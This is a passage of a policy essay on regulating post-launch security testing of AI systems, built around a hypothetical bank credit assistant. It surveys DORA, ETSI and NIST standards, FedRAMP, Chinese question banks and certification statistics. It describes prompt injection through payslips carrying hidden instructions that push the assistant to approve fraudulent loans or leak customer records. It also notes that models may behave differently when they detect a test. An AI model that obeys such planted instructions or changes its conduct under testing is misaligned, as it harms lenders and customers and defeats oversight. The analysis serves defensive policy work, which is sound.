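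The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules, which closely follow TIBER-EU, an older European framework. The firms to be tested include banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, and the largest exchanges and insurers. The authority in charge of the tests can exempt any of these firms whose risks don't justify a test, and can add other firms.

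Suppose the credit assistant's bank is on the list. A small control team inside the bank organises the test, and officials from the authority follow every stage. The bank's security staff, called the blue team, are not told about the test. If they expected an attack, they would be more alert than usual, and the test would overstate how well the bank can defend itself. The people involved use a code name where possible to keep the test secret.

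The bank first chooses which critical functions to test. Under Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, each test must cover "several or all" of them, on live systems. The authority must approve the scope, so the bank can't pick only its strongest systems. In this example, the scope includes lending, and therefore the credit assistant. The control team must also plan for accidents, since a test on live systems could crash them or expose real customers' data.

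An outside company then spends about four weeks gathering threat intelligence on ways into the bank and groups likely to use them. It might report that a gang has been taking out loans under false names with forged payslips. The testers turn these findings into a plan with specific goals, called flags. A flag could be getting a loan approved for an applicant who doesn't exist, or sending a copy of a customer record outside the bank.

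The attack itself lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers collect information about the bank, prepare their tools, break in and try to move from one system to the next. They might submit payslips with hidden instructions through the ordinary application page, see which instructions the assistant follows and adapt the wording. This is much closer to the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used than to a fixed list of attacks.

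If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up" with the authority's agreement, such as a login to the brokers' mailbox, as if they had stolen it. This is sensible because one strong filter at the entrance would otherwise stop the testers from finding weaknesses behind it, and a criminal with more than 12 weeks might get past that filter.

After the test, the testers and the blue team each write a report. They then replay the attack together, step by step, so the blue team can see what it missed. They also discuss or try other attacks, including ones the testers didn't have time for. The bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors see the plan and a summary of the results.

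Finally, the authority issues an attestation, and an annex sets out its contents (Springlex, *Article 14 Attestation*, 2025). The attestation confirms that the bank carried out the test according to the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the test too. It doesn't certify that the bank is secure, and a bank would still receive it if the testers reached every target.

A bank faces no formal penalty if security testers break into its systems, so it has less reason to hire weak testers. The vendor of a high-risk AI system, by contrast, can't sell the system if it fails the vendor's own test, which gives the vendor a reason to choose an easy one.

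### Outside suppliers

Banks cannot exclude a system from a test just because a supplier provides it. DORA requires them to identify the outsourced systems that support their critical functions, and they remain responsible for the test even when a supplier takes part. Contracts for such services must require the supplier to cooperate. Under the Commission's rules, a supplier's staff can join the control team or be part of the blue team without being told about the test.

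This works well for the credit assistant's vendor, but is harder to apply to the developer that hosts the language model. The bank has a contract with the vendor, but only the vendor has one with the developer. Unless the vendor's contract with the developer passes the duty on, the bank may have no direct way to make the developer cooperate. The rules also forbid testers from including systems outside the agreed scope without authorisation. Testers without that authorisation could send hostile payslips to the assistant, if the developer's terms of use allow it, but could not attack the developer's servers.

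DORA allows *pooled tests*, in which several financial firms test a shared supplier together. These are meant for cases where separate tests could harm the supplier's other customers or compromise the confidentiality of their data. If 40 banks used loan tools built on the same hosted model, one pooled test would replace 40 separate tests of the developer. It could also be more thorough, because the banks could share the cost of better testers. But each bank would still need to test its own documents and connections, since a mailbox connected to one bank's tool can create a weakness that the other banks don't have.

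### Cost and results

The Commission's rules give a rough idea of the labour involved. An external red team must have a manager with at least five years of relevant experience and two testers with at least two years each. The intelligence company must supply at least two people. If all of them worked full time for the minimum or usual period, the test would take 44 person-weeks:

3 × 12 + 2 × 4 = 44

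That is most of a working year for one expert, not counting the bank's own staff, the preparation and the repairs. A large bank can easily afford this every three years, but a vendor with 15 employees probably could not, which is a good reason not to copy the whole exercise for every high-risk AI system.

Outsiders can learn little about the test results. Testers may not disclose them without authorisation, since a list of a bank's weaknesses would help criminals. DORA's first three-year testing period also runs until January 2028. The rules on timing and team size draw on experience with TIBER-EU, which suggests that supervisors found those tests worthwhile. Figures on how many flags testers captured or how many weaknesses banks fixed would be stronger evidence. Supervisors could publish such figures for all banks combined without exposing any one of them.

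Three years is also a long time between tests in AI security. If a new attack appears at a random moment, the next test will start 18 months later on average. A 12-week test attack takes up less than 8% of the three years, so the rest of the time the bank has to rely on its yearly tests and its monitoring.

### What DORA requires after the four events

DORA's other rules partly cover the period between tests. A bank must record, test and approve changes to its computer systems, and must have staff who gather information about new threats and analyse their likely effects.

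| Event | What the bank must do under DORA | Where the duty may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A: the developer updates the hosted model | Test the change | The bank may not know about the update unless a supplier tells it |
| B: researchers publish a new attack | Analyse how the attack could affect the bank | DORA sets no deadline and doesn't say that the bank must try the attack |
| C: the bank connects the brokers' mailbox | Test and approve the change before use | The bank may test whether the mailbox works, without testing whether it lets in hidden instructions |
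| D: customer records leak | Report the leak if it counts as a major incident | Someone has to notice the leak first |

DORA is clearer than the AI Act about the mailbox, because it requires the bank to test the change whether or not it counts as a substantial modification.

DORA also gives the bank a reason to test the assistant. The vendor may be satisfied with its pre-launch results, but the bank will lose money if applicants can manipulate the assistant into recommending them for loans.

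### US guidance on bank models

American banks had a well-established system for checking many kinds of statistical models, including those for credit scores and fraud detection. It followed SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in 2011. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026.

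Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank generally validates a model before first using it and then monitors whether it still performs as expected. Independent experts with enough standing to get changes made should challenge the model throughout its life. The bank should also validate products it buys from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. How often a bank should validate a model depends on the model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats an earlier clarification that community banks don't have to validate models every year.

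A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers the formula a bank has used for decades to score loan applicants, but not the credit assistant, which is newer, less predictable and much easier for an applicant to manipulate. The footnote leaves banks to choose controls for such systems through their own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns themselves, especially about agents.

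The exclusion is partly justified, because the guidance relies heavily on comparing a model's predictions with later outcomes, which is a poor way to detect attacks. Suppose a bank makes 9,000 loans and normally expects 2% of borrowers, or 180, to default. By chance alone, the number will usually be between about 154 and 206. If 20 applicants use hidden instructions to get loans and all of them default, the total rises to about 200, which is still within the range the bank would expect. But the regulators could have kept the parts that suit generative AI, such as independent challenge and checks on vendors, and added attack testing.

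Even for ordinary models, the guidance has little force. It says that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework to help examiners assess generative and agentic AI. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", in line with a recent executive order, and lists credit decisions among the uses it covers. Under the framework, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. That makes sense for the credit assistant, because its ability to look up records and send emails matters more than how advanced its model is.

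The OCC's framework covers several subjects that matter for security testing, but it creates no enforceable standards. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before launch and after material changes, treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of what attackers can target, and adjust its testing to how much the use matters. An examiner can use the framework to ask why a bank hasn't tested its credit assistant by attacking it, but a bank that hasn't done so breaks no rule in the framework.

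Examiners' questions can still change what a bank does. Federal examiners now ask about AI governance, outside suppliers and "kill switches" for turning a system off during routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

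Bank examiners now have less power to insist on testing. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that in August 2026 the two agencies told examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of processes and paperwork. A missing attack test is easy to dismiss as a process problem until someone exploits a weakness it would have caught. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat warned that the new limits could obstruct the oversight needed for AI risks.

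### What carries over to AI

The EU keeps threat-led tests secret because defenders behave differently when they expect an attack. Secrecy is also useful for testing language models, which may change their behaviour when they detect a test. A fake payslip submitted through the bank's real application page, among thousands of real ones, gives the model few clues that it is being tested. Testing on live systems could therefore show the model's normal behaviour more accurately than laboratory tests with invented applicants, although the tester has to make the payslip convincing.

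The relationship between a bank and its supervisor is harder to copy. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor knows it well and can have officials follow a test for months. The credit assistant's vendor needs no licence, and an authority that enforces the AI Act may be responsible for many companies whose products have little in common. It couldn't assign officials to each company, but it could do so for a few very widely used systems, just as DORA reserves its hardest test for firms whose failure would affect many others.

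Qualified testers are also scarce. External red teams need at least five references from earlier work, and the Commission's list of skills includes writing exploits, breaking into buildings and deceiving employees but doesn't mention machine learning. A team could meet every requirement and spend 12 weeks inside a bank's network without thinking to hide an instruction for an AI system in a payslip. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet all the requirements if it manages the extra risk. This could allow it to hire language model specialists who have never worked for a bank. It would be better to add machine learning skills to the list for any test that includes an AI system.

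Replaying an attack also takes more attempts with a language model. In ordinary software, an attack that worked once will usually work again until someone fixes the flaw. A language model's answers vary, so the same payslip may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. An attack that works one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the bank can't conclude from five failed replays that its repair to the credit assistant worked. It would need 14 replays to have a 95% chance of detecting that such an attack still worked.

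## Technical standards and government purchasing rules

DORA requires a bank to choose "appropriate" tests, and the AI Act requires a vendor to reach an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Neither law specifies how many payslips with hidden instructions a tester should try on the credit assistant, or how soon someone should try a newly published attack. Lawmakers usually leave such details to technical standards written by committees of experts.

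Following a standard is normally voluntary, but it becomes nearly compulsory when a law rewards it, as EU law does with harmonised standards, or when an important customer refuses to buy without it. AI security standards are generally firm about testing before launch and much vaguer about testing afterwards. Chinese standards give the most precise numbers, and the US government's rules for buying cloud services set the strictest timetable.

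### ETSI's baseline

In a European standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can ignore every "should" and still claim to comply. This distinction matters in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), published by ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing. ETSI adopted the current version, 2.1.1, on 8 December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the UK government's code of practice for AI and on guidelines from British and American security agencies.

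The standard requires developers to test every model or system before they release it. The organisation that puts a system to use must test it again before deployment. For the credit assistant, the vendor and the company hosting the model are both developers, and the bank is the organisation that deploys it. The standard's requirements for the period after launch are weaker.

| Event | What ETSI's standard contains | Strength |
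|---|---|---|
| A: the developer updates the model | Treat a major update as a new version and test its security again | Should |
| A: the developer updates the model | Help customers evaluate the change, for example with early access | Should |
| B: researchers publish a new attack | Update staff training if the threat is substantial, but no new test | Shall, for the training |
| C: the bank connects the brokers' mailbox | Analyse the security risks of a new setting or configuration option | Shall |
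| D: customer records leak | Log what the system and its users do | Shall |
| D: customer records leak | Analyse the logs for security breaches | Should |

A company could therefore train its employees to recognise a new attack without trying it on its own product. The standard requires the company to analyse threats to its systems but only recommends reviewing that analysis regularly. It sets no interval for reviews or tests.

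One provision could make the rule for Event A stricter. Under it, developers and deploying organisations "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using". A new version of the hosted model is arguably such a model, so the vendor would have to evaluate it, even though the provision on updates uses "should" rather than "shall". However, the evaluation would not have to include attacks.

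The recommendation on early access would help the vendor. ETSI gives the example of "versioned APIs", which let a customer choose which version of a model its software uses. The vendor could keep the credit assistant on the old version until it had tested the new one. But ETSI uses the word "should", so the model's developer doesn't have to offer this.

National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. Adoption doesn't oblige companies to follow it. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard. A vendor that follows the standard may have a safer product, but the product is not presumed to comply with the AI Act.

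### The draft standard for the AI Act

The standard meant to provide that presumption, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026), is still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote it at the Commission's request. The public could comment on it from 15 May to 15 July 2026, according to the listing by DIN, the German standards body (*Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, 2026).

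To make up for missed deadlines, CEN and CENELEC decided that six of the most delayed draft AI Act standards could go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the comment stage. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards were due to be finished in the last quarter of 2026. The final cybersecurity standard does not appear to have come out by early December.

The draft has a clause on testing, with subsections on adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, neither of which Article 15 of the AI Act names. These definitions would make it harder for a vendor to argue that payslips with hidden instructions are outside the scope of its tests.

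A subsection called "Life cycle triggers" suggests that certain events or stages in a system's life will require tests. For the credit assistant, it matters most whether a newly published attack is one of them. If the final standard listed only releases and modifications, it would not cover Event B. It could also make matters worse, because a vendor that did nothing about the new attack could cite the presumption that it complies.

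CEN and CENELEC acknowledge in the draft that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and they do not guarantee protection against all attacks. The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure if the provider justifies the change in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because good methods for testing agents are still being developed, but no outsider would have to read the credit assistant vendor's justification before launch.

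Standards also take much longer to write than attacks do. Nannini and colleagues point out that recent surveys of attacks on AI agents came too late for the January 2026 working drafts. Any list of attacks in a standard will be out of date by publication, even if the committee adds a few more. It would be better to require a method, such as searching for attacks published since the last test and trying those that could work on the product.

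### NIST's guidance

The *AI Risk Management Framework* is NIST's broadest document on AI. Version 1.0, from January 2023, organises AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation, but does not specify how often. Following it is voluntary.

NIST is adapting its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers protecting AI systems, using AI to defend other systems, and resisting attackers who use AI. It is a preliminary draft. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST held a workshop that month to help it prepare the next draft. Like the framework it builds on, the profile is voluntary, so companies can use it to set priorities, but it doesn't require them to run tests.

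A third project could have more force. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, such as limiting who has access to a system, and US federal agencies must use it for their own systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one type of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which includes programs that rank job applicants. The outline proposes scanning for vulnerabilities on three occasions:

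- when the organisation deploys the system;
- after significant changes to the model or the data pipeline that feeds it;
- at intervals that the organisation sets according to its risks.

The overlay outline lists testing before launch, after the system changes and at scheduled intervals. It doesn't list a new attack on an unchanged system as a reason to retest, although an organisation could choose very short intervals. The outline also names penetration testing and continuous monitoring as controls that the finished overlay may include.

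The rule about significant changes is as hard to apply as the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications. In the same outline, NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour.

The credit assistant will need a different overlay because it uses generative AI and acts as an agent. NIST plans separate volumes for both. These are necessary because the outline's advice on malicious input won't always protect such a system. It recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. This works when commands have a recognisable format, but an instruction hidden in a payslip can be an ordinary English sentence.

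NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the newest document. The main update on the page was the project's new name, which follows the executive order on the term "Super Intelligence".

### FedRAMP and the power of a large customer

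A government can make a standard binding on its own suppliers without passing a new AI law. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, reviews the security of cloud services that US agencies use, and its requirements are based on SP 800-53. Only cloud companies that want to sell to agencies have to meet these requirements, and they have to keep meeting them.

FedRAMP calls the work after approval "continuous monitoring". Under its established process, a cloud company must:

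- scan its systems for known vulnerabilities every month and report those it has not yet fixed;
- fix high-risk vulnerabilities within 30 days and moderate ones within 90;
- have an independent assessor check a selection of its security controls every year and carry out a penetration test;
- have significant changes assessed.

A company that doesn't keep up with FedRAMP's requirements can lose its authorisation and, as a result, its federal customers. The details of those requirements are changing because FedRAMP has been moving since 2025 to FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence.

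Suppose the vendor sells a hosted version of the credit assistant to the Small Business Administration, a US agency that lends money after disasters. Like the code scans that might satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, the monthly scans would not detect that the model follows instructions in a payslip. The yearly penetration test could detect this if the assessor knows how to attack language models and includes the assistant's documents in the test. The vendor would therefore report on its security every month, but an assessor would test the assistant's main weakness at most once a year.

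FedRAMP partly covers Event B. When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issues an emergency directive about a serious new flaw, FedRAMP can ask cloud companies to report whether the flaw affects them. A directive about a new kind of prompt injection could in effect require a retest, because companies would have to try the attack on their own systems to answer honestly.

Private customers can use the same method. A large bank could require the vendor to test the assistant every month with newly published prompt injections and to fix any weakness within 30 days. A small bank may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

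### China's question banks

Chinese standards give a number for how often a company should refresh its tests, which is very rare in this field. The first version is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260-003 formed the basis of a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

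Both documents describe a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which the company should update at least once a month. The questions cover 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and violations of privacy. The assessor draws a random sample and counts the acceptable answers. Two smaller banks test whether the model refuses only the questions it should.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
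|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could produce harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last row serves the same purpose as the harmless prompts that Majumdar and Chavan recommend, and other regimes could copy it.

The 2024 document only recommends the size of the main bank and the monthly update, and TC260 specifies that failing a recommendation does not affect the overall result. The 2025 standard uses firmer wording for both but puts them in an appendix "for reference". Both documents require the 90% pass mark.

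A company can also refresh the questions without running the tests, and neither document sets an interval for running them. The company must have a procedure for reassessing the model after important updates, and it must monitor and evaluate the service regularly, with no stated frequency. If researchers published a new attack in June, the company might add it to the question bank in July and not test the model against it until the next important update. The documents also set no minimum number of new questions, so replacing one question out of 2,000 could count as refreshing the bank.

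The pass mark can also hide serious weaknesses. The 2025 appendix suggests at least 20 questions on privacy and 20 on personal information. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains only the minimum 40 on these topics, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them. A model could fail all 20 and still score 98%. A 90% pass mark is also far too low for resistance to attack. If each hidden instruction independently had a 10% chance of working, a gang that submitted ten payslips with one instruction in each would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

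The banks mainly test what a model writes, not whether an outsider can take control of it. The Chinese word *anquan* in the title means both "safety" and "security". CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translations, mostly chose "safety" because the standard is more about unforeseen problems than deliberate sabotage. The 2025 standard does require companies to monitor input continuously for injection attacks and data theft, but it does not require them to devise attacks of their own.

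GB/T 45654-2025 is recommended rather than mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, but it may be hard to avoid in practice because it supports the official filing process. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion. Under the 2024 document, companies submit a safety assessment report when they file. They may do the assessment themselves, but the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for security and legal compliance must sign it. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

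These rules probably wouldn't cover the credit assistant, since they apply to services for the public and only the bank's employees use the assistant. They would be more likely to cover a chatbot that advised the bank's customers about loans.

### Certifying a process or a product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers, which together make up an "AI management system". The standard is voluntary, but customers can ask suppliers for a certificate.

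To get a certificate, a company hires a certification body, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and check whether the company follows its procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and renewal requires a full audit. Between audits, the company must repeat its AI risk assessment at intervals it sets and when significant changes occur. The standard does not specify which attacks to try or how many may succeed.

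An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that auditors found the company's management of AI to be in order. A product certificate would have to show that a particular version of the credit assistant resisted a particular set of attacks on a particular date. A company with excellent procedures can still sell a product that is vulnerable to attack.

In Event B, the vendor launches the credit assistant in January 2028 and receives its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March. Its written procedure requires a risk review every April and October and an attack test before each new release. The company holds its April review on time. On 2 May, researchers publish a way of hiding instructions in PDF files that works on the assistant. Under this schedule, the next risk review is not due until October, and the next attack test is not due until the next release.

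The vendor has no release planned, so its procedure does not require a test. For five months, until October, any applicant who has read the research can make the assistant recommend a loan, and the certificate stays valid during that time. When the auditors return in February 2029, they find the minutes of both reviews, a complete training record and a test report for every release. Everything matches the procedure, so the certificate remains valid.

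A strict auditor might reasonably object that the vendor should have treated the publication as a significant change in its risks, but the audit would still come nine months after the attack appeared. The auditors would also normally give the vendor time to correct its procedure before suspending the certificate.

The certificate is still useful if the vendor's testing procedure is good. For example, if the vendor had promised to try every relevant new attack within five working days, the auditors could compare the dates when attacks were published with the dates of the vendor's tests and find any attacks it had skipped. Without such a promise, they would mostly be checking that the vendor kept to a slow timetable.

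prEN 18282 seems to treat management systems similarly. It recommends an AI management system in a non-binding annex, while its clause on testing is in the main text. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the EU has not made ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard for the Act.

By contrast, a product certificate gives definite information about the credit assistant, but its test results can become outdated the next day. Vassilev's proof is a further reason to distrust any certificate of complete resistance to attacks. A useful product certificate would name the model version, the connected tools and document sources, the attacks tested and the test date. It would expire when the model, tools or sources changed, like the evidence in Srivastava's proposal, and also when a relevant new attack appeared.

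Until such certificates exist, the bank can ask the vendor for the same information: a list of the attacks published since the last release, with the date the vendor tried each one and the result. The bank would learn more about Event B from that list than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

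## What regulators can require

A bank can ask its vendor which new attacks it has tried and what happened. A regulator could go further and make the vendor keep attacking its own product for as long as anyone uses it. The argument for such a law has five premises:

1. Security declines after launch.
2. Monitoring misses attacks that nobody has tried yet.
3. Companies test too little unless the law makes them.
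4. Testing finds weaknesses early enough to fix them.
5. The benefits are greater than the costs.

Regulators have a good case for requiring attack tests after launch. That case doesn't show that every AI system needs constant testing, because the benefits depend on how much damage an attack could do and how quickly the vendor can fix the flaws.

### The case for continuous testing

A security test result becomes less useful over time, even though a system's security can improve. A developer may add a better filter, and AISI found that some newer systems were much harder to jailbreak than older ones. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their models. One of them, DeepSeek, kept the same model name for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. DeepSeek listed the changes in its release notes, but a customer who didn't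 read them would have had no reason to retest.

A test result can also go out of date when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. Eide and Holt's *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, would require a new certificate for an unchanged robot once its workplace differs too much from the one where it was tested. A new kind of forged payslip would be a similar change for the credit assistant.

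Monitoring logs cannot record an attack that nobody has tried, so testing is most valuable where the first successful attack does lasting damage. For example, if a hidden instruction sends customer records to a stranger, noticing it a minute later is too late. Sometimes a quick response to the first attack is enough. When a hidden instruction produces one bad recommendation and the loan officer notices, the vendor can block the method before the bank loses much.

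The evidence that companies test too little is mixed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents in use, found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Some companies may have tested their agents without publishing the results. Eighteen of the agents had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting weaknesses.

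A stronger economic reason to expect too little testing is that the vendor bears only part of the losses that testing would prevent. Suppose a year of attack tests would cost the vendor €100,000 and prevent €300,000 of losses on average. If banks and their customers bear 80% of those losses, the vendor saves only €60,000, so it doesn't pay for the tests. Participants in the NIST workshops described by Rao and colleagues said something similar about monitoring, which companies have no incentive to build unless customers will pay for it. A small bank often can't solve this problem by contract the way a large bank can.

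Testers also have to find a weakness early enough for the vendor to repair it before attackers find it. Suppose testers would take two months on average to find a particular weakness and attackers would take six, and that each group's chance of finding it stays the same from day to day. The testers have a 75% chance of finding it first. But if the repair takes four months, about as long as Microsoft needed for EchoLeak, the vendor has only a 39% chance of finishing before an attacker finds the weakness. Testing twice as fast would raise this to 44%, while halving the repair time would raise it to 54%.

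A duty to test therefore needs a duty to repair, or at least to limit the damage in the meantime. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which considers markets where AI agents deal with one another, proposes continuous attack testing and immediate repairs. If necessary, the agents would stop interacting until developers had installed the repairs. The credit assistant's vendor could similarly switch off the email tool while it worked on a fix.

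It is hard to judge whether continuous testing is worth the cost, because nobody seems to have measured how many incidents it prevents. If a year of tests costs €100,000 and reduces the chance of a serious leak from 5% to 2%, the tests pay for themselves only if a leak would cost more than about €3.3 million. A leak from a loan tool used by 40 banks could easily cost that much, but one from a program that sorts a small lender's holiday requests would not.

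The vendor may also be able to get most of the benefit for less money. It could run a stored set of known attacks automatically every day, and pay skilled testers to look for new ones every few months, before major changes and after an important attack is published. Eide and Holt similarly propose measuring robots automatically at all times and doing a full evaluation only when a measurement gives cause for concern.

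### The case for checks before launch

Some mistakes cannot be corrected after launch. For example, a developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

If testers find a dangerous jailbreak a month after a developer releases a model's weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. An attacker can keep the old version or retrain the new one to stop refusing harmful requests. A regulator worried that a model could help someone build biological weapons should therefore require tests before the weights are released, and testers should assume that attackers will remove the safeguards.

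Later tests are still useful for products built on open-weight models. If the credit assistant runs on a downloaded model, the model stays the same until the vendor changes it, and testers can examine it as closely as they like. The vendor can also add new filters around it. The product may therefore be easier to keep testing than one built on a hosted model, even though the model's developer no longer controls the weights.

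Hosted models can cause irreversible harm too. Although a company can switch one off within minutes, it cannot take back leaked bank records or instructions for making a pathogen.

A regulator also has the most leverage before launch, when the company wants to start selling and nobody depends on the product yet. Withdrawing a product later can hurt its users, as happened when Anthropic shut off two models for everyone after the US government's order. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows how to account for this harm. Suppose an AI system starts to fail in 20% of cases, people doing the same work fail in 1%, and each failure costs €1,000. Switching to people prevents €190 of harm per case on average, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than €190 to the cost of each case. A regulator that counted only failures would favour withdrawal even if switching added more than that.

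Checks before launch can make later testing much easier. Before approving the credit assistant, a regulator could require the vendor to show that it can identify the exact model version, give testers a realistic test account, warn every customer and switch off a tool within an hour. After launch, the vendor could add each successful attack to the tests for the next release. The regulator could also keep some leverage by making the approval expire after a year unless the vendor submits new results.

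### What a clean test result proves

A regulator that requires tests has to decide how many are enough. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is 5% when their success rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. After 3,000 failed attacks, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.1%. (The earlier refund example used a stricter cut-off of 2.5%, which gives about 3.7/n.)

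A success rate of 0.1% still means about 1,000 successes in a million attempts. A popular product could realistically face that many, since participants in the contest studied by Zou and colleagues made 1.8 million attempts in a month. To be 95% confident that a million attempts would produce less than one success on average, a tester would need to see about three million attacks fail in a row.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers wrote 100 versions of each of 30 basic ideas, the 3,000 attempts might reveal little more than 30 would, and the limit after 30 failed attempts is about 10%.

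The bound does not hold if real attackers use different methods from the testers. Suppose 99% of real attacks resemble the tests and always fail, but the other 1% split the hidden instruction between two documents, which no tester tried, and always work. A million attempts would then produce 10,000 successes, ten times as many as the test result seemed to allow. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves more generally that a finite test cannot rule out an attacker who stays inactive until the test is over.

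Testers can get more information from a small test by measuring how close each attack comes to working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, instead of recording one success or failure. The highest probability rose in a regular pattern as they tried more prompts, so they could extend the pattern to predict the risk from a much larger number of prompts.

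When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, but forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were too low about a third of the time. The method also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompt as the testers and that attackers don't adapt. The credit assistant's vendor could use it to estimate what would happen if ten times as many applicants copied a known attack, but not to predict what a gang would do after studying the assistant's defences.

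### Certificates that state a failure rate and expire

In October 2026, deVadoss proposed treating conformity as a measured rate instead of a property that a system simply has or lacks. A certificate would state:

- the exact configuration tested, including the model version, prompts and tools;
- the mix of cases that the system is expected to handle;
- the maximum failure rate and the level of confidence;
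- the expiry date;
- what will replace the system if the certificate lapses.

The certificate would lapse on its expiry date, or earlier if the configuration changed or monitoring showed too many failures. In deVadoss's main example, the limit is a 5% failure rate and the auditor checks 400 cases. The system passes if it fails no more than 11 of them, or 2.75%. The pass mark is well below 5% so that a system whose true failure rate is at or above the limit has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

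As deVadoss notes, the EU AI Act's conformity assessment has no set confidence level. The vendor's own declaration under internal control also has no expiry date, unlike the certificates that outside assessors issue for some other systems. The proposal would give a bank much more information than a CE mark does, so the bank could compare the failure rates of two loan tools and see when each result went out of date.

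The results depend on which cases are tested. A vendor could claim that nearly all its documents will be simple payslips, which its tool handles well, when many will be long email chains. In deVadoss's simulations of systems that should fail, choosing a favourable mix raised the average chance of passing from 0.2% to about 46%. A large enough penalty for misstating the mix brought that chance back to about 0.2%. But the regulator can impose the penalty only if it can see what the system handles in real use.

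A 5% average can also hide a dangerous weakness in one part of the system. Suppose brokers' emails make up 1% of the credit assistant's documents, and the assistant fails on 15% of them but only 2% of everything else. The assistant would still pass the 400-case audit about 85% of the time. An auditor would need 312 emails to check them properly, and would have to sample about 31,200 documents at random to find that many. Sampling the mailbox separately would take far less work, but someone has to realise beforehand that it needs its own test.

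Vendors could also keep retaking the audit until they passed by chance. If a bad system has a 2.5% chance of passing each time, 24 attempts give it a 46% chance of passing at least once. A regulator could prevent this by making the pass mark stricter after each attempt, but in deVadoss's simulations the strictest version of this rule also failed most of the acceptable systems.

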